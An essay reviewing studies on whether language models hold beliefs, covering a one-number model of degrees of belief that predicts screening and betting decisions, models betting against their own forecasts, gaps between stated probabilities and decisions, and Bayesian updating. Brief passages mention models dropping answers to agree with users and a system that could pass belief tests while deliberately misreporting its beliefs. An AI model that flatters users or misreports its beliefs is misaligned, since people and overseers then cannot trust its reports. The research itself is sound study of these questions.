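Smolin and Wilder asked 16 questions about him, each in its own prompt. Three asked how likely he was to have the disease, with the answer given as a number between 0 and 1, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as one of five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One asked only whether to screen him. Four set a threshold, for example that he should be screened if the probability is at least 20%. Four offered a bet that wins some points if he has the disease and loses one point if he doesn't. The last four stated how much worse it would be to miss the disease than to screen a healthy man.

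They did this for 500 patients from a US health survey and for 500 cases in each of two other domains. One was Werewolf, a party game in which most players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. The model read the game so far and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the other domain, the model read about two versions of a survey experiment and judged whether the first would produce a higher average response than the second.

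The method assigns each case a hidden number z between 0 and 1. The higher z is, the more strongly the model is taken to believe that the man is ill, that the player is a werewolf or that the first version will score higher. Smolin and Wilder infer z from some of the answers, such as the three about probability, and use it to predict the others. They use one set of cases to work out how each kind of answer depends on z and another to test the predictions.

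### From a degree of belief to a decision

Suppose a bet wins 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 if he isn't. Someone who gives the illness a probability of z expects to gain on average if 4z is more than 1 − z, so the break-even point, or threshold τ, is 0.2. A bet that wins r points or loses 1 has a threshold of 1/(r + 1). The threshold for screening is also 0.2 if missing the disease is four times as bad as screening a healthy man.

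A language model may decide differently when asked the same question twice, so the formula gives a probability of acting:

logit Pr(act) = α + β[logit z − logit τ]

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). The number α measures the model's general inclination to act, and β measures how closely its decisions follow z. If β is 0, z has no effect on the decisions. If β is very large, the model acts almost every time z is above the threshold and almost never when it is below.

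Suppose α is 0, β is 3 and τ is 0.2. If z is 0.3, its odds are 3/7, which is 12/7 times the threshold odds of 1/4. Multiplying the logarithm of 12/7 by 3 is the same as cubing 12/7, so the odds that the model accepts the bet are (12/7)³, or about 5 to 1, a probability of 0.83. If z is 0.1, the odds of acceptance are (4/9)³ and the probability is about 0.08. The table gives the results for the four bets in the experiment, with the same α and β.

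| Points won if the patient is ill | Threshold τ | z = 0.1 | z = 0.2 | z = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

We can also infer z from a decision. Suppose z is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. If the model accepts the bet that wins 4, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.83/(0.83 + 0.08), or about 0.91, that z is 0.3. The estimated probability that the model will also accept the bet that wins 2 then rises from 0.20 to 0.35. Smolin and Wilder do the same with every possible value of z and up to 15 answers at once.

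### How well one number did

The main measure of the predictions' accuracy is the concordance index, a more general version of the AUROC used for truth probes. It is the share of pairs of cases with different answers that the predictions put in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. The nine models tested ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in those models' answers. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower, roughly in order of the models' general ability.

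In these tests, Smolin and Wilder had already seen how the model answered each kind of question in other cases. They then made the task harder. They fitted the formula to two ways of posing the decision, such as thresholds and costs, and used it to predict decisions about bets. They also fitted it to two domains and predicted decisions in the third. Finally, they changed both the domain and the way of posing the decision. For the most capable models, the predictions still put nearly all pairs in the right order and accounted for roughly 60 to 80% of the variation. For weaker models, the predictions became much less accurate.

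Adding a second hidden number made no detectable difference to the predictions. It could easily have helped, because if a model had given more weight to avoiding a missed diagnosis in some patients than in others, regardless of how likely the disease was, one number would have had to represent both that weight and the probability. A more flexible curve relating z to the decisions didn't help either.

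For the best models, asking for the probability directly was over 90% as successful at predicting decisions as inferring z from all the other answers. Weaker models' stated probabilities predicted their decisions less well. They also tended to treat equivalent questions differently, for example by requiring a higher probability to accept a bet than to act on a stated threshold, whereas the strongest models hardly did this.

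Smolin and Wilder dropped every case in which a program couldn't read all 16 answers. This left only 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, so its results there may not be typical. They dropped no cases for GPT-5.6 Terra.

### Is the number a belief or only a score?

Examiners use a very similar formula to predict which questions a student will get right, with the student's ability in place of z and the question's difficulty in place of τ. The formula may fit well, but nobody concludes that ability is a belief. A good fit shows that one quantity underlies many answers, but we need another reason to call that quantity a degree of belief.

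Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, similarly argues that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. He thinks a system has beliefs only if we can predict its behaviour by comparison with what a rational agent in its position would believe and do. Without such a standard, we could explain any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs and desires. This view is close to Dennett's intentional stance, which Wilder cites.

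We should therefore ask how well we could predict decisions without the standard. We could train a supervised predictor, a program that learns from examples, to predict a model's decision about a bet from its other 15 answers, without assuming that any answer expresses a probability or that the model prefers winning points to losing them. For familiar kinds of question, it would probably do about as well as z. Smolin and Wilder compare their formula only with more flexible versions of itself, not with a predictor of this kind.

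The supervised predictor would have trouble with unfamiliar questions. If it had only seen thresholds and costs, nothing in its training would connect a bet that wins 9 points to a threshold of 10%. We can connect them because we know what the words mean and assume that the model will do what it expects to turn out best. "Screen him if the probability is at least 10%" and "you win 9 points if he is ill and lose 1 if he isn't" share few words, but they should lead someone to the same decision, whatever their degree of belief that he is ill. Pylyshyn's posters and telephone calls belonged together for the same kind of reason.

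Someone could now write the equivalence as a formal rule that takes the number 9 from the prompt, computes 1/(9 + 1) and compares the result with a score. This rule doesn't mention belief, and it would predict as well as Smolin and Wilder's formula because it is the same formula. But we couldn't use it to predict answers to a new kind of question, such as how much the model would pay for insurance against the patient being ill. To extend it, we would have to ask again what a rational agent with that degree of belief would do.

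Replacing the word "belief" with "score" therefore changes very little. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica makes fun of such replacements. Her speaker tries to present a study of medical decisions by language models, but the audience objects to "beliefs". The speaker offers "subjective distributions", then "belief-like representation", "risk representations" and "pseudo-probability vectors", and has barely begun to state a result when the audience interrupts and the moderator ends the talk. In the comments, Jessica adds that she isn't recommending casual use of the word. In decision theory, "belief" is the usual name for the probabilities an agent reports.

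The success with unfamiliar questions is good evidence that a belief description captures something an ordinary predictor would miss. It doesn't settle whether the models have beliefs, and Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. A representational realist would want to know which inner state corresponds to z, but these experiments measured nothing inside the models.

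In Chalmers's terms, a system has a "quasi-belief" that p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p, whether or not the system really does. The strongest models seem to have quasi-beliefs about kidney disease. An interpretationist would count these as real beliefs, provided that such predictions succeed often enough. But the definition in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (Goldstein and Lederman, 2025) covers beliefs and desires together, and in most of these prompts the researchers supplied the desire by stating a threshold, a cost or a payoff. We can therefore learn little from the results about what the models want when nobody has told them what to want.

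As with the truth probes, the 16 answers don't settle the content of the belief. A model that estimated how likely a doctor would be to diagnose kidney disease could give the same answers.

### Models that bet against their own forecasts

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models often act against the probabilities they state, based on tests of seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B, in three settings.

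One experiment used 366 questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus, all opened after the models' training data ended. The researchers asked each model how likely an event was, then told it the market's probability, gave it an imaginary $100 and asked it to bet. If a model thinks an event has a 60% chance and the market gives 45%, it should bet that the event will happen. No model made the bet its own forecast implied in more than 79% of cases, and the GPT models made the opposite bet more often than not.

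The models understood the task. When the event was a fair coin landing heads and the market put heads at 25% or 75%, every model except Gemma 2 9B always chose the right side. Random variation can't explain the GPT models' results either. A model whose forecast is close to the market's might land on either side from one attempt to the next, but that alone would lower its success rate towards half, not below it.

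Pal and colleagues also told the models to maximise either their expected winnings or the logarithm of their money, the second of which calls for smaller bets. The sides the models chose under the two instructions had a correlation of around 90%, so the bets agreed with one another but not with the forecasts. The models may have used some other estimate when they bet, or followed a fixed habit, such as backing whichever side the market favours.

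In a second setting, the models answered 400 trivia questions and could use a search tool that they were told was reliable. Pal and colleagues tested whether models searched more often when they were less confident, without assuming a right level of confidence at which to search. They scored this from −1 to 1, where 1 means that lower confidence always went with more searching. The scores were mostly positive but well below 1, and for some models they were close to 0.

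In the third setting, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. We would expect a model to defend the answers it is sure of and change the others. On the same kind of scale, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and GPT-4o mini scored 0.88, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is stronger in many other respects, scored only 0.44.

The results also depended on how the researchers measured confidence. In the third setting, Llama scored 0.04 when they took confidence from the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false", and 0.59 when they asked it the question 100 times and counted how often it gave the same answer. Pal and colleagues accept that both methods may fail to measure the confidence that the model acts on, and raise the possibility that it has no single confidence of this kind.

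*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar gap. Models gave useful estimates of how likely they were to be right, but mostly kept answering even when wrong answers were penalised so heavily that they would have done better not to answer.

### What a stated probability leaves out

Pal's betting test assumes that we know what the model is trying to achieve. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) presents a way to test stated beliefs without this assumption.

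They reason that if a stated probability is the belief behind a decision, it should reflect all the model's information about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses it in 50 of them. If 20 of the diagnosed patients are ill but only 10 of the other 50 are, the decisions carry information that the stated probabilities left out. This holds whatever the model's preferences are, as long as they don't vary with the details of each patient.

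Yamin and colleagues tested four AI models on four kinds of diagnosis. The heart disease and diabetes tasks used real data, and the tasks on fever and crying in children used an expert's statistical models. For 200 cases of each kind, they asked each AI model for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, with five repetitions. The AI model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

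All 16 combinations of model and diagnosis failed the test. To see how much the stated probabilities left out, Yamin and colleagues trained a program to use those probabilities to predict who was ill, and then let it use the decisions as well. Averaged across tasks, adding the decisions reduced the program's mean squared error by 15% for Llama 4 Scout, and by 5 or 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with either a lot of reasoning or very little. The reduction varied widely between tasks. For heart disease, it was 10% for GPT-5 with a lot of reasoning and 22% for DeepSeek-R1.

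A second test is whether decisions shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. In six others the evidence was compatible with such a shift but didn't establish it, and Llama's decisions about fever contradicted it. Both tests are needed, because a system that stated random probabilities and made random decisions would pass the first.

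Even if a model passed both tests, we would know only that it behaved like some roughly rational agent with the beliefs it reported. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sophisticated enough system could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

The researchers also checked whether the models' stated probabilities were consistent with one another. Suppose half of a group of patients exercise, and a model gives a 10% chance of diabetes for those who do and 30% for those who don't. It should then give 20% for a patient from this group if it isn't told whether the patient exercises. The language models usually broke this rule by much more than a simple statistical program trained on the real frequencies did. Models that did well on the decision tests were not always consistent in this way, so a stated probability can predict a model's decisions fairly well even if it doesn't fit with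 the model's other probabilities.

Beliefs should also change in the right way when new evidence arrives. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways a language model can take in evidence. Some led to changes close to what Bayes' rule requires, while others seemed to follow a rule of thumb the model had learned. The rules of thumb often produced better results on tasks than exact calculation.

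An invented example shows how this can happen. A model gives a patient a 10% chance of a disease and says that a test is positive for 90% of ill people and 30% of healthy ones. After a positive result, Bayes' rule gives

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25

If the model gives 0.5 instead, its answer is inconsistent with its own figures. But if the test is in fact positive for only 10% of healthy people, 0.5 is correct. The model would then have responded to the evidence better than it described it. We could predict that response only by attributing to the model a belief about the test that differs from the figure it gave.

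Other studies have found mixed results. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* reports that larger and more capable models follow Bayes' rule more closely, at least before fine-tuning. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds that models follow it fairly well at the start of a game and then get worse. It measures the correlation between the changes in the models' beliefs and the changes Bayes' rule required. For beliefs read from inside the models, this correlation fell below half its starting value by the tenth round of simple games and by the third turn of more complex ones. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that the weight a model gives to a piece of evidence depends on where that evidence appears in the prompt.

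### Can both sets of results be right?

Differences between the models tested may explain part of the disagreement. Smolin and Wilder found high coherence only in the most capable models, and most of those that Pal and colleagues tested are older or smaller. Pal and colleagues found that models tended to act more consistently on tasks they were better at, with an average correlation of about 0.5. But GPT-4o mini did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro when users challenged its answers, so general ability can't be the whole explanation. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* studied a related task and found that newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would succeed at, although Claude models did improve. Smolin and Wilder's study has no model in common with Pal's or Yamin's, so we can't say how much of the disagreement comes from the models.

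The tasks differ too. Smolin and Wilder asked for one decision at a time and usually specified what counted as a good one. Pal's models had to respond to a market price, decide whether a search was worthwhile or respond to a user who disputed their answer. In that last case, a model might give up an answer it still believes, because it has learned to agree with users. This explanation would let us keep the belief description, but we would need independent evidence for it, just as we would if we explained a failed prediction about a person by a hidden wish. One could test it by having the same challenge come from a source the model has no reason to please and checking whether the model still changes its answer.

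The studies also use different criteria for failure. Suppose a model's stated probability for an event is 60%, and it turns down a bet that would win 2 points if the event happens and lose 1 if it doesn't. It should accept this bet at any probability above a third, so Pal's method would count the refusal as a contradiction. In their main analysis, Smolin and Wilder estimate a separate threshold for each question from the model's behaviour. If the model regularly refuses such bets unless its probability is above 70%, they would predict the refusal. They require only that the model accept more often as z rises.

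This fairly tests whether one quantity underlies the answers, but it is a weak test of whether the model acts rationally on that quantity. The tests on unfamiliar bets are stricter because the payoffs set the threshold, and the model can't have a special one for each bet. The strongest models did well on these tests too, so the more lenient way of counting doesn't explain their success.

Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models may have degrees of belief but turn them into probabilities and decisions unreliably, which could explain some of the difference for these models. People do this too, and we don't usually conclude that someone has no opinion about the weather just because she can't put a consistent number on it. This explanation fits models whose answers rise and fall together but are too high or too low, though not the GPT models that bet against most of their own forecasts, because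 no fixed threshold or exaggeration in their numbers would obviously produce that pattern.

Yamin's results are the easiest to reconcile with Smolin and Wilder's. Yamin tested whether a single stated probability contains everything relevant to a decision. Smolin and Wilder inferred a degree of belief, z, from many answers, which should leave out less of the relevant information. When they applied a version of Yamin's test to z, the strongest models' decisions carried little information about the truth beyond what z already contained. The two papers measure that information differently, so we can't compare the amounts directly. Both results make sense if a strong model's stated probability is a good but imperfect report of what guides its decisions.

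The stated number may also reflect something besides belief. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that a model's confidence in an answer depends more on how committed it is to that answer than on whether it is right. The kidney question should be less affected by this problem, because the model gives a probability for a fact about a patient without having given an earlier answer.

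### Whose belief is it?

So far we have said that "the model" believes something, without specifying what "the model" refers to. It could be the weights, which are the same in every conversation; an instance, meaning the weights plus the text of one conversation; or a persona, meaning a character that appears in many conversations. Smolin and Wilder find these options in work by Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers, and Goldstein and Lederman, and show how we could measure which option it is useful to credit with a belief.

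Two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reasoned about 30 cases in each domain, five times per case, without giving a number. They then continued from each piece of reasoning five times, this time giving a probability. For instance, a model might give answers around 0.25 after focusing on the patient's age, but around 0.12 after focusing on his normal blood pressure. On average, differences between the pieces of reasoning explained about half of the variation in the probabilities that a model gave for the same case.

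Smolin and Wilder also used answers from one conversation to predict others. Answers that followed the same reasoning usually gave better predictions, sometimes much better, than answers that followed different reasoning about the same patient. But answers from a different conversation were still useful. So part of what we call the model's belief seems to belong to the weights, and part to the particular conversation.

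This experiment also answers the objection that z only describes the patient and so isn't a belief. An old man with high blood pressure is more likely to have kidney disease, and a model that responds to his age and blood pressure will tend to recommend screening, accept bets and state high probabilities. But the patient was the same in every conversation, so his condition can't explain why a model's answers differed between conversations yet agreed within each one. A sceptic could still point out that the answers agree because they continue the same text, but a person's decisions also agree because they follow from the same reasoning, and we take this as a sign that she has made up her mind.

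We don't know whether the strongest models would give the same result. In the main experiment, each of the 16 prompts included an instruction to reason before answering, so each answer came after its own reasoning. The most capable models were still highly predictable, which suggests that their reasoning mostly led to similar conclusions across separate conversations. For those models, it may matter less whether we attribute the belief to the weights or to the instance.

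Smolin and Wilder didn't test personas, but a similar experiment could. We could have a model play Darwin in some conversations and itself in others, infer its degrees of belief about heredity from some of the Darwin conversations, and use them to predict the remaining conversations of both kinds. If they predicted the Darwin conversations well and the ordinary ones badly, it would be useful to attribute these beliefs to the persona. Wilder asks whether a language model is better understood as a platform that can simulate many agents, or as one agent that has its own beliefs whatever role it plays. If it is one agent, some contradictions between its personas may show that its beliefs are incoherent, whereas on a platform they are no more puzzling than disagreements between two people.

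A model may not hold stable beliefs even within a single conversation. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, a model had to choose something secretly, as in twenty questions, and answer yes or no to a user's guesses. What it seemed to have in mind shifted from turn to turn. The choice never appeared in the text, whereas the conversations about kidney disease contained written reasons that every later answer could draw on. If this difference matters, a model's temporary beliefs may last only as long as the text that supports them.

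If we counted a new believer whenever two answers conflicted, we could keep any belief description despite the conflict, much as we could by adding a new context after each failed prediction. Counting a new believer is justified only if identifying that believer lets us predict further answers, as the shared reasoning did in Smolin and Wilder's experiment.
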